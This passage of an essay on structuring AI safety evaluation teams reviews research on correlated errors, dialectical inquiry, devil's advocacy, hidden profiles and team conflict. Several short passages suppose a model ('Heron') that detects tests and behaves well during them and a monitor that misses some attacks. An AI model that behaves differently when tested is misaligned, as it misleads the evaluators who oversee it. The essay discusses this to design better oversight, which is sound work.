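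Agreement between the teams is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If both teams raise the alarm, the chance that the model is hazardous is 72 per cent with independent errors but only 36 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, not much above the 27 per cent that follows from one team's alarm. If both teams clear the model, the chance is 0.6 per cent with independent errors and 1.2 per cent with correlated ones. If the teams disagree, it is about 11 per cent in both cases, roughly twice the starting rate. That may be too low to justify cancelling a launch but high enough to justify more tests.

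### Dividing the work

The arguments so far assume a fixed set of evaluation methods, but over several years a company also has to decide which methods to develop. The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its effort when one approach looks better than another. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

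The chemists' individually sensible choices produce a bad result for the group, because each person added to a method improves its chance of success by less than the one before. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it has a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's maximum chance of success and k is how quickly the chance approaches that maximum as people are added. He assumes for simplicity that at most one method can succeed. With 20 chemists, k = 0.2, and p set at 60 per cent for X-rays and 30 per cent for model-building, the group succeeds 59 per cent of the time if everyone uses X-rays. The best split puts 12 chemists on X-rays and 8 on model-building, and succeeds 78 per cent of the time.

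Kitcher then showed that selfish motives can come close to the best split. Suppose the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of it. Crowding lowers each chemist's chance of the prize, so some switch to the less promising method. With the same numbers, they settle at 15 and 5 and succeed 76 per cent of the time.

If a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields anything, no single person gains by switching to it, and the group can get stuck on its current method. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole team at once. His model also favours putting everyone on the better method when that method could absorb the whole group and still not reach its potential, so an evaluation team of ten may be right to specialise in one.

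An AI company does not need a prize because its managers can assign people to each method. Kitcher's argument supports giving each camp a separate budget large enough to be useful, but it gives no reason for the camps to argue with one another. He distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it, and the community needs its members to pursue different theories. Someone who examines a model's internals can do valuable work while privately expecting the capability tests to be more informative.

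### Limiting communication

Seventeen years later, Zollman found another way for a group to keep several approaches alive. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated researchers who must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
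2. Each uses the treatment that he or she currently thinks best and records the results. Only the new treatment yields useful information.
3. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.
4. They repeat this until everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure of the new one.

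If every researcher goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects the evidence that could show the new one is better. Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favor it test it, and both happen to get results that count mildly against it. If all four share their results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and they abandon the better treatment for good. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own results, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have tested the treatment again.

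In simulations of thousands of groups, researchers arranged in a ring, where each saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often as a group than those in groups where everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with a much wider range of settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Zollman had given the new treatment a success rate of 50.1 per cent, against 50 for the old. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 51 per cent, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right in 99.12 per cent of runs and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was right in every run but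 took 1,977. Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the treatments had similar success rates, there were few researchers and each round produced little data.

Model evaluation seems hard in this way, since there are few teams and serious failures are rare. But Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding good data when data are scarce. Researchers can keep testing an approach that looks unpromising, or agree in advance how much evidence they need before dropping it. An AI company can adopt both rules and still let every camp read every result.

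The model also fits research planning better than release decisions. In the model, a group gets trapped because people stop testing what they no longer believe in. In the weeks before a release, a company can order all five kinds of evidence whatever the camps think of them, so sharing results does not stop the testing. In research planning, however, if one company's work on model internals disappoints and every rival hears about it, they might all close their model-internals teams before anyone has tried a better technique.

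Clear historical cases are scarce. Philosophers have often cited research on peptic ulcers, which a bacterium usually causes. A large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and on the usual account it turned researchers away from the right explanation for decades. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found hardly anyone still pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, so his error could not have caused researchers to abandon it. Laboratory evidence supports the model somewhat better. Zollman cites several experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups search for solutions by keeping their behaviour more varied.

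Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that sustain variety can also do harm if they stop a community from agreeing promptly on a theory that works. In a company, that would mean rival camps still disputing a test method years after the evidence had settled the matter.

### Diversity against ability

Hong and Page (2004) make the boldest claim for mixed groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, ten randomly chosen search procedures working together beat the ten that performed best individually, apparently because the best ones were similar and got stuck in the same places. They also offered a theorem to explain the result.

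In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial once its errors are corrected. The theorem assumes that every procedure sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever one is stuck short of the best answer, some other procedure can improve on it. A group containing every procedure therefore always succeeds, while the comparison group, many identical copies of the single best procedure, sometimes fails. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random group, so she credited the original result to randomness.

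*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more mildly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when. Their assumptions are especially doubtful for evaluators. Some hazards may escape every camp's notice. Hong and Page's procedures can also identify a better answer once they find it, but a camp that reports a hidden danger in Heron may be unable to prove it to the others.

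### Camps in one organisation

When evaluators work for the same company, the assumption of independent errors is likely to fail first. Their errors can be correlated because they share logs and tools, but also because of how the model behaves. If it detects tests and behaves well during them, every team that relies on its behaviour will miss the same hazard, while the teams' false alarms may remain unrelated. If two teams' misses have a correlation of 0.5 and their false alarms have none, the second team prevents 5.25 misses per 1,000 models but adds 85.5 false alarms. Adding that team is then worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, which is twice the earlier figure.

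Averaging also requires everyone to estimate the same thing. Heron's tester and auditor answer different questions, so their answers can't be sensibly averaged. A custodian could ask each camp for the probability of a specified harm within a year, but some camps would be guessing well outside their expertise. Employees may also share a bias if their pay or standing depends on the launch, and adding more employees will not cancel it.

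Adding a second team may make each team check less carefully, because it trusts the other to catch what it misses. If each team's miss rate rose from 30 to 45 per cent, two independent teams would together miss 20 per cent of hazards, and more than half of the expected gain would be lost. The calculation also assumes that the chief executive does not overrule either team.

Companies therefore have reason to choose a second team partly because it tends to miss different hazards from the first. If the first team misses 30 per cent of hazards and an equally good second team's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, 19.5 per cent of hazards get past both teams. With a weaker second team that misses 40 per cent, but independently of the first, only 12 per cent get past both, though there are more false alarms. To choose between them, a company would need to know how often two methods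 miss the same fault, which it could measure by planting faults in models and auditing them blind.

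## Experiments on devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

A second evaluation team may catch a hazard that the first one missed, whereas organised argument is meant to make a group examine the assumptions behind a plan. For more than fifty years, management researchers have tested whether it does, mostly by giving small groups a business problem and telling some of the groups to argue about it.

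### Mason's field study

*A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969) began this research. It argued that a planning technique should expose the assumptions under a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better ones. Mason thought existing techniques often did neither, and he tried his own at a company called RMK Abrasives.

*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes Mason's trial with top executives who had split into two groups with almost opposite views of how their business worked. They had no time to test the assumptions behind either view before deciding. Mason showed that operating figures such as profit and return on investment could each support either side's plan. He then presented both cases himself, stressing their assumptions, and allowed no new evidence into the debate.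 Afterwards he asked the executives to write a new plan that dealt with the contradictions he had exposed.

The executives had thought they were arguing about the figures. The behaviour auditor and the examiner of internals could likewise argue about Heron's 300 clean audits when they disagree about an assumption. But Mason had no comparison group, and because he presented both sides himself, his own skill may explain part of the result. Simko notes that later field studies also did not compare dialectical inquiry with any other procedure.

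Mason's collaborator Ian Mitroff and others later refined the method. In one version, participants rate each assumption for importance and for how certain they are of it. "Heron's monitor will catch patient criminals" would score high on importance and low on certainty, so the group would examine it first. *Dialectical Approach*, Mason and Mitroff's 1981 summary of the procedure, adds a step after the debate. The whole group pools the assumptions and discards the unacceptable ones. If two assumptions still compete, the group rewrites them so that both sides can accept them or devises a simple test to choose between them. This is a clear improvement on the 1969 version for evaluators, because they can often run the test.

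### How laboratory groups carried out the procedures

Most of the later research took place in laboratories. Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, set out the typical steps. In devil's advocacy:

1. The group splits in two. One half writes recommendations and the assumptions behind them, while the other half stays out of it.
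2. The second half looks for faults in this work and presents them.
3. The first half changes whatever it thinks the critics have shown to be wrong.
4. The two halves repeat this until both accept the outcome.

In dialectical inquiry:

1. The group splits in two. One half writes its assumptions and the recommendations that follow from them.
2. The other half starts from opposing assumptions and works out a different set of recommendations.
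3. The two halves hold a long debate, each defending its own position.
4. The whole group then agrees on a final set of assumptions and recommendations.

The members of a consensus group all work together toward a shared understanding of the problem and a solution everyone prefers, often with a facilitator. Many experiments also include an "expert" condition, in which people receive a single plan from a supposed expert and no criticism of it.

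All three procedures end with the group agreeing on a decision, so the experiments compare groups that agree after an organised argument with groups that agree without one. They do not test George's arrangement, in which an executive hears the argument and then decides alone, or an organisation whose camps stay separate from year to year.

### Early experiments without a debate

Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, pointed out that executives in the field studies had generally liked dialectical inquiry, but that nobody had shown it produced better plans. Simko describes the two controlled experiments they ran. In the first, 84 business students made predictions from a set of indicators, sometimes with conflicting advice and sometimes with advice that largely agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but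 it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate.

In the second experiment, 108 undergraduates each ran a small simulated shop that sold two products. They set prices, product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, some received a plan and a counter-plan, some a plan and a critique, some a single expert plan, and some no advice. Students who received the critique earned higher profits than those with the counter-plan or the expert plan in all three simulated markets, and higher profits than those with no advice in two of the three.

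The students in both experiments read documents prepared by others and did not debate, which was very different from what Mason's executives did. Mitroff objected that dialectical inquiry was a way for people with a real interest in a problem to invent new options through heated argument. On that view, giving students two finished plans removes most of the method.

Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, raised the more specific doubt that some earlier differences between the two procedures may have come from the way researchers presented them. They found signs in their own data that the order in which people received the material could affect the results. Much of this research asked people to predict a number from several imperfect clues. In one such experiment, 96 undergraduates predicted the ratio of a company's share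 price to its earnings from its liquidity, stock turnover and debt. The doubt applies less directly to the shop experiment, which measured profit instead of accuracy in prediction. However, that experiment still tested written advice rather than argument.

### Groups that argued face to face

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published an experiment that addressed the missing debate and became the usual reference point for later work. They gave groups of MBA students a business case and assigned each group to dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Judges who taught and researched management scored the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

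According to Simko, groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept their group's decision and more eager to keep working together.

The procedures themselves partly produce the result for assumptions. Dialectical inquiry requires half the group to start from opposing assumptions, so its members are likely to think harder about assumptions than members of the other groups. The result for recommendations is more informative because every group had to make recommendations, and the consensus groups could spend all their time on them.

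Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with what its members had produced alone. Groups that used either conflict procedure did significantly better than their average member, and often better than their best one. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than even their average member. A company that asks its evaluators for a joint assessment presumably wants it to be better than what the average evaluator would produce alone. The consensus groups seem to have failed to use good ideas that their members had, which organised criticism may help to prevent.

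In the next experiment, reported in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had fast-rising middle managers who were involved in strategic planning use the procedures more than once. The conflict groups again made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepted the decisions less. This time dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did not differ, so the earlier advantage of dialectical inquiry on assumptions may not be dependable.

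Under all three procedures, managers with more experience made better decisions, rethought their views more, reacted more favourably and needed less time. A company that tries organised argument or consensus once, finds it slow and unpleasant, and gives it up may therefore be judging it at its worst.

A better decision can produce a worse result if the staff who must carry it out are less willing to accept it. Suppose a conflict group chooses safeguards for Heron that would prevent 80 of every 100 misuses if staff applied them fully, and a consensus group chooses safeguards that would prevent 70. If staff reluctance reduces the benefit by a fifth for the conflict group's safeguards and by a twentieth for the consensus group's, the first set prevents 64 misuses and the second prevents 66.5. These numbers are invented, and the case experiments provide no real ones because nobody carried out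 the plans.

### Critique or counter-plan

Researchers argued for years about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was the better way to introduce conflict. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) statistically combined the results of past studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. According to Simko, Schwenk concluded that neither procedure was better.

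Later work slightly favors devil's advocacy. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a business case, and chose a better one, than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk also read the earlier research as showing that both conflict procedures improved on expert advice. Expert advice is easier to improve on than consensus, because the expert condition offers no second opinion.

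*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's. The case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Results also depended on whether people took an active part in the argument or only received its output. Most of the field studies lacked comparison groups, so they cannot show that dialectical inquiry is better. They may still reflect a benefit that does not appear in short experiments, such as executives coming to understand a rival's position.

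A critique might work better than a counter-plan in the laboratory for two plausible reasons. Schwenk and Cosier suggested that someone with a plan and a counter-plan tends to choose between them, whereas someone with a plan and a critique has to go back to the evidence. Tung and Quaddus report the second reason, that critics become less attached to their objections than planners do to an alternative plan, which makes agreement easier.

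Neither reason is enough to decide what a company should do about Heron. A critic can show that the case for open release is weak, but someone has to write a counter-plan for the executive to see vetted access as a worked-out option. Devil's advocacy seems better suited to decisions about a single proposal, such as whether a safety case is sound.

The type of task may also matter. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 experiment by Audrey Murrell and two colleagues, who found that devil's advocacy helped with disjunctive tasks, where a group has to settle on one good answer. It hindered additive tasks, where the group's output is the sum of what its members produce, and had no effect on conjunctive tasks, where everyone must succeed for the group to succeed. Choosing how to release Heron resembles a disjunctive task, and getting through 300 audits resembles an additive one. A company might therefore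 have its evaluators argue over how to design the audits and interpret the results, but not while they run the tests.

### Null and contrary results

Robertson (2002), in *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, found no significant difference among dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and unstructured discussion in decision quality, commitment to the decision, task conflict or personal conflict. The experiment assigned 72 undergraduates to 12 groups of six, with four groups using each method, while 36 trained observers recorded conflict and checked how well the groups followed their instructions. With so few groups, two methods would have had to differ by about 1.6 standard deviations in a simple comparison to reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

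Experiments with groups that work through computers have had mixed results. Tung and Quaddus summarise three earlier ones. In the first, both conflict procedures led to more valid assumptions than consensus did. In the second, only dialectical inquiry did. The third found no difference in assumptions, but both conflict procedures led to better recommendations. The results of Tung and Quaddus's own experiment, with 37 groups of about five people, favoured conflict over consensus. However, it examined what kinds of conflict arose, how groups handled them and whether members found them productive, so it is weaker evidence about the quality of decisions.

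Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005) compared online groups over repeated sessions. Groups using dialectical inquiry thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply, but they were no more effective than groups using a consensus procedure. This suggests that how thorough a debate feels to its participants is a poor measure of its effectiveness. Members of the consensus groups again accepted their decisions more readily, and they were more willing to work together in future.

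The consensus groups also differed between studies: Robertson's received no guidance, while others followed a procedure. Fjermestad's review notes that groups seeking consensus without a procedure often do worse than groups that have one, because a few people dominate, the group considers too few alternatives and nobody criticises the ideas. An experiment that compares structured debate with unstructured discussion may therefore measure the benefit of having any structure, rather than the benefit of debate itself. A fairer comparison would use a consensus procedure that requires everyone to speak and list alternatives before the group settles on one.

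*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) replaced the business case with a computer game in which groups ran a company over several periods. Sixteen groups of four students played it over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played it in a day. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested significantly more in factories and in research and development than groups using devil's advocacy, consensus or no set procedure. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of long-term thinking, though a company can also invest too much. Simko's 1992 dissertation reported that dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus in a similar game, where the measures included return on investment.

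The more surprising result was that both conflict procedures left players more satisfied than consensus did. Chanin and Simko write that participants found the debates "exhilarating". This contradicts the 1986 experiment, whose design they had otherwise copied. The study had only two groups of managers per procedure, so it cannot overturn the earlier finding, but it suggests that organised argument need not leave people dissatisfied. People may enjoy disagreeing more in a game than over a written case.

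Simko also tested a variant called dialectical exchange, in which the two halves of a group write separate plans, swap them, and each argue for the other's. It performed about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry, and group members perceived significantly less conflict. In a dialectical exchange at Heron, the capability tester would make the best case for the behaviour auditor's verdict, and the auditor for the tester's. That should show whether each understands the other, although Charlan Nemeth's studies of assigned dissent give reason to doubt that people argue as effectively for views they do not hold.

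### Forecasts with a known answer

Forecasts can be checked against actual results, while judges can disagree about whether a strategy is good. The psychologist Janet Sniezek used this in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), which compared four group techniques on predictions of real sales. According to *Improving deliberation*, four groups of five undergraduates saw 14 months of sales figures from a campus shop and predicted the next month's. Everyone first made a forecast alone. Sniezek averaged the individual forecasts and measured how much each technique reduced the error of that average.

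| Technique | How the group reached its forecast | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Members discussed who was the best forecaster and submitted that person's estimate | 7.5% |
| Delphi | Members gave anonymous estimates over several rounds, without meeting | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | Members listed reasons why sales might be above or below the average, then agreed on a new estimate | 1.3% |
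| Consensus | Members talked until they agreed | 0.8% |

The gap between dialectic and consensus is half a percentage point. With so few people and one kind of problem, that is no basis for preferring either. The dialectic technique was also much milder than dialectical inquiry, since nobody had to defend a rival position. The experiment does suggest that discussion added little to an average that took almost no effort to compute.

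The groups were fairly good at choosing their best forecaster, but after the discussion the chosen members moved their estimates toward the group's average, which raised their error by 8.5 per cent. The best individual forecasts beat the average by 11.6 per cent, more than any technique achieved. Students predicting a shop's sales can see from past months who tends to be right, but Heron's evaluators have no such record for rare disasters, so they could not safely copy the dictator technique by choosing one camp and ignoring the rest.

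Delphi, in which people give anonymous estimates with reasons and revise them over a few rounds, is easier to adopt. *Improving deliberation* cites a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups beat simple averages in 12 of 14 studies. If the custodian wants the probability that Heron will cause a specified harm within a year, the evidence favors Delphi over debate. It favors debate when the group has to produce a plan.

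### From business cases to AI models

The judges' ratings are the hardest part of this research to apply to AI safety teams. Management academics scored the plans in the 1986 experiment, and their scores are meaningful because they broadly agree on what makes a business plan good. The methodological camps have no such agreement about release plans. If all five scored a plan for releasing Heron, the capability tester would mark it down for ignoring the threshold, and the forecaster might mark it up for the same reason. The shop experiment avoided this problem by measuring profits, and a written critique did help there, but an AI company has no comparable score that arrives within a few weeks.

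The participants also had less to lose. Simko observes that a student group knows it will break up when the case ends, while the members of a real planning team have to live with their decision and with one another. He doubts that people in companies would attack a plan completely if top management seemed to favour it. Heron's critics might hold back in the same way when the chief executive has already announced a launch date. Fjermestad names leadership as the factor missing from the experiments, although managers were clearly involved in the field studies. The laboratory results therefore give little guidance on how organised criticism works when the person hearing it has a stake in one answer.

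Laboratory groups also shared the same information, so every member could check an argument against the same few pages. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged that their participants received everything from one source, whereas real strategists must find out what they need to know and where to get it. Heron's evaluators hold different evidence and may be unable to check one another's. They have more to gain from an exchange, but outsiders will find a confident claim about the model's internals harder to challenge than a claim about a business case everyone has read.

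Intelligence analysis offers a closer parallel, because analysts also judge hidden dangers from incomplete evidence. A 2004 American law requires them to use formal techniques of this sort. The dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works. It also surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and found that about one in three had never used the techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had been trained in them or believed in their value. Time pressure had no significant link to use. An AI company that orders its evaluators to argue, without teaching them how or persuading them that it helps, may likewise find that some never do.

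The agencies could have produced better evidence, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* concluded that they had promoted the techniques strongly and made little effort to find out whether they worked. AI companies release too few models to learn much from releases alone, but they make many smaller judgments, such as whether a suspicious transcript shows real sabotage. They could assign a critic to a random half of these judgments and compare the error rates of the two halves.

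## Experiments on sincere dissent and the costs of conflict

In most experiments on devil's advocacy, the critic objected because a researcher had asked them to, whereas members of a methodological camp believe their objections. Employing several camps costs much more than appointing a critic for an afternoon, so a company needs to know whether people respond better to sincere critics.

### Identical arguments, sincere and assigned

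The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2001, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose from eight bands, ranging from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000.

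The messages on each screen came from a program. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant, while the third either agreed or argued for high compensation. When the third dissented, participants all read the same arguments, but some believed they were the colleague's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked the colleague to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these, separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what participants had read, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the largest number of original thoughts and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the view they already held, which Nemeth and her colleagues call bolstering. This compares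 devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, so it does not show that an assigned critic is worse than no critic.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, asked whether it matters what the group knows about the critic's own opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the researchers typed in scripted objections. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In three others she was a devil's advocate, and the group knew she privately agreed with her assigned position, knew she disagreed with it, or did not know her view. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and to higher scores on a combined measure of number and quality, than any version of devil's advocacy. The three versions did not differ from one another.

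One devil's advocate was known to believe her own arguments. She held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, but the benefit of dissent disappeared because someone had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot hope to change her mind, and because playing a role takes less courage.

If that is right, a company can make sincere dissent less effective by making it official. Heron's examiner of internals may sincerely think the 300 clean audits prove little. But if the chief executive introduces her as the person whose job is to object, her colleagues may spend the meeting defending the audits. Standing camps face a milder version of this problem, because everyone knows their members are paid to look for a particular kind of danger. A camp is harder to dismiss this way if it sometimes clears a model.

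Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not accuracy. The compensation question had no correct answer, and a person who lists ten solutions may still choose a bad one. Nemeth's account omits the number of participants and the average counts, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The scripts also removed some of what a sincere critic would bring to a real meeting, such as knowledge of the subject and the ability to respond.

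A company might get some of the benefit just by inviting criticism. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues gave 52 groups of five American women 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. Groups encouraged to debate and criticise produced significantly more ideas than groups without special instructions. They did not produce significantly more than groups told never to criticise, so the experiment mainly shows that criticism need not stop people from contributing.

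Combining sincere and assigned dissent may also help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. Some groups had members who really disagreed, some had an assigned devil's advocate, and some had both. This tendency fell in the groups that had both. A custodian who already has sincere critics may therefore still gain from asking someone to attack the plan the group is starting to favour.

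### When the answer is spread across the group

Psychologists have used a task called a hidden profile to test whether dissent makes groups more accurate. Each member knows some facts that everyone knows and some that nobody else does. The shared facts favour a worse option, and members can identify the best one only by combining their facts.

Heron's camps could face such a problem if they had not all received the same file. Suppose everyone knows about the clean audits and the 97 attacks the monitor caught, and so leans toward open release. Only the examiner of internals knows that the test signal was strong in 200 audits. Only the writer of the safety case knows that company staff designed the staged attacks, and only the forecaster knows that criminals prefer the type of attack the monitor missed. No single fact changes anyone's mind, but together the three favour vetted access.

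Groups are bad at pooling information that is divided among their members. In the original experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when the information was divided. Groups often decide by comparing preferences before discussing the facts. When they do discuss facts, they mention shared ones more often, partly because more people can bring them up.

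Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. They asked students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most students therefore preferred the wrong candidate.

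After studying the facts, the students stated their preferences and then handed in all their papers. The researchers used the preferences to form groups of three that agreed or disagreed, then told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that they had to decide unanimously. The results for 135 groups were:

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
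| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. The disagreeing groups also relied less on repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's preference. In one group that agreed from the start, members exchanged no facts. They named their preferences and chose the candidate they all liked.

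However, this benefit is the least certain result in the table. Of the 46 groups in which members disagreed but nobody was right, 12 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 28 groups that agreed. One more success among the groups that agreed would have made the difference statistically insignificant, and nearly three quarters of the groups that disagreed still failed. Having one member who already preferred the best candidate made a much larger difference, although that member had no better information than the others. This is a good reason to hear from several camps, since doing so raises the chance that at least one starts with the right answer.

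The amount of disagreement mattered little. Groups with one dissenter chose correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for groups in which all three members disagreed. For this kind of problem, two camps might give a company much of the benefit of five, as long as one of the two is right.

Disagreement between factions may work less well. Stasser and Titus also tried to form groups of four in which two members favoured one wrong option and two favoured another. These groups found the best option 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this was a poor test, because at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences. But they also suggest that two factions may influence each other differently from a majority and a lone dissenter. This possibility matters here because camps are factions,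 and their members can back each other up instead of listening to the other side.

The groups in which everyone had all the information did better than any group that relied on disagreement. So once evaluators have recorded their own judgments, a company should circulate the evidence in writing before it organises a debate. Written evidence will not be enough on its own. The students could understand every fact about a pilot, but a forecaster may not see why a pattern in Heron's internals matters. Debate is most useful for facts like this, whose importance only a specialist can explain.

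The experiment compared sincere disagreement with agreement, and Nemeth compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Neither study shows that groups choose more accurately with a sincere critic than with an assigned one. The case for standing camps depends on that claim, which currently rests on the assumption that more balanced thinking leads to better choices.

Less demanding methods may achieve part of the same effect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with a norm of critical discussion made better decisions on hidden profiles. They also cite evidence that, when a leader's own information favours the wrong option, groups decide better if the leader invites participation than if the leader is directive. If Heron's chief executive opens the meeting by praising open release, the camps may never discuss the facts against it.

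### A language model as the critic

An AI company could give the critic's role to a language model. If Nemeth's explanation is right, this would probably achieve little, because everyone would know that the model had been told to object and had nothing to lose by objecting. But the critics in her experiments were supposed to be human, and people might find a correction from a machine easier to accept than one from a rival for promotion, or easier to ignore.

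A model might be more useful for dealing with hidden profiles. It could read each camp's notes before the meeting and list the facts that only one camp had mentioned. The model would not need any convictions to do this, and the camps could check its list against their own notes. A company could test this by giving human groups the pilot problem with and without such a list and comparing how often they choose C. In real evaluations, the company should avoid using Heron or a close relative, because either might leave out the same dangers that the AI auditors and graders had missed.

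### Conflict in working teams

The students who chose a pilot parted after about 100 minutes, but colleagues at a company have to keep working together. Surveys of real teams are less encouraging. Researchers first distinguished task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal. They later added process conflict, over who does what and how, and status conflict, over rank and influence.

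By 2000, management textbooks commonly taught that task conflict was useful and relationship conflict harmful. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) combined the results of 30 studies and found that teams with more of either kind tended to perform worse, with correlations of −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. Task conflict was also linked to worse performance in teams with complex work, where its defenders had expected it to help. The correlation was −0.20 for decision-making teams and −0.26 for project teams, but close to zero for production teams.

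De Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, presents a meta-analysis of 116 studies, first published in 2012 with Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn. With more than 80 further studies included, task conflict now had almost no overall relation to performance. The correlation was slightly positive in top management teams (0.09) and negative in teams lower down (−0.21). It was also more favorable in studies that measured decision quality or financial results rather than overall performance. On these results, a debate among executives about releasing Heron would be more promising than constant argument among the staff who run the tests.

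The most recent of the three analyses is less favourable again. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, searched for studies up to January 2023 and included 268 samples. They found a small negative correlation for task conflict and larger ones for the other types:

| Correlation with team performance | Task | Relationship | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −0.23 | −0.22 | – | – |
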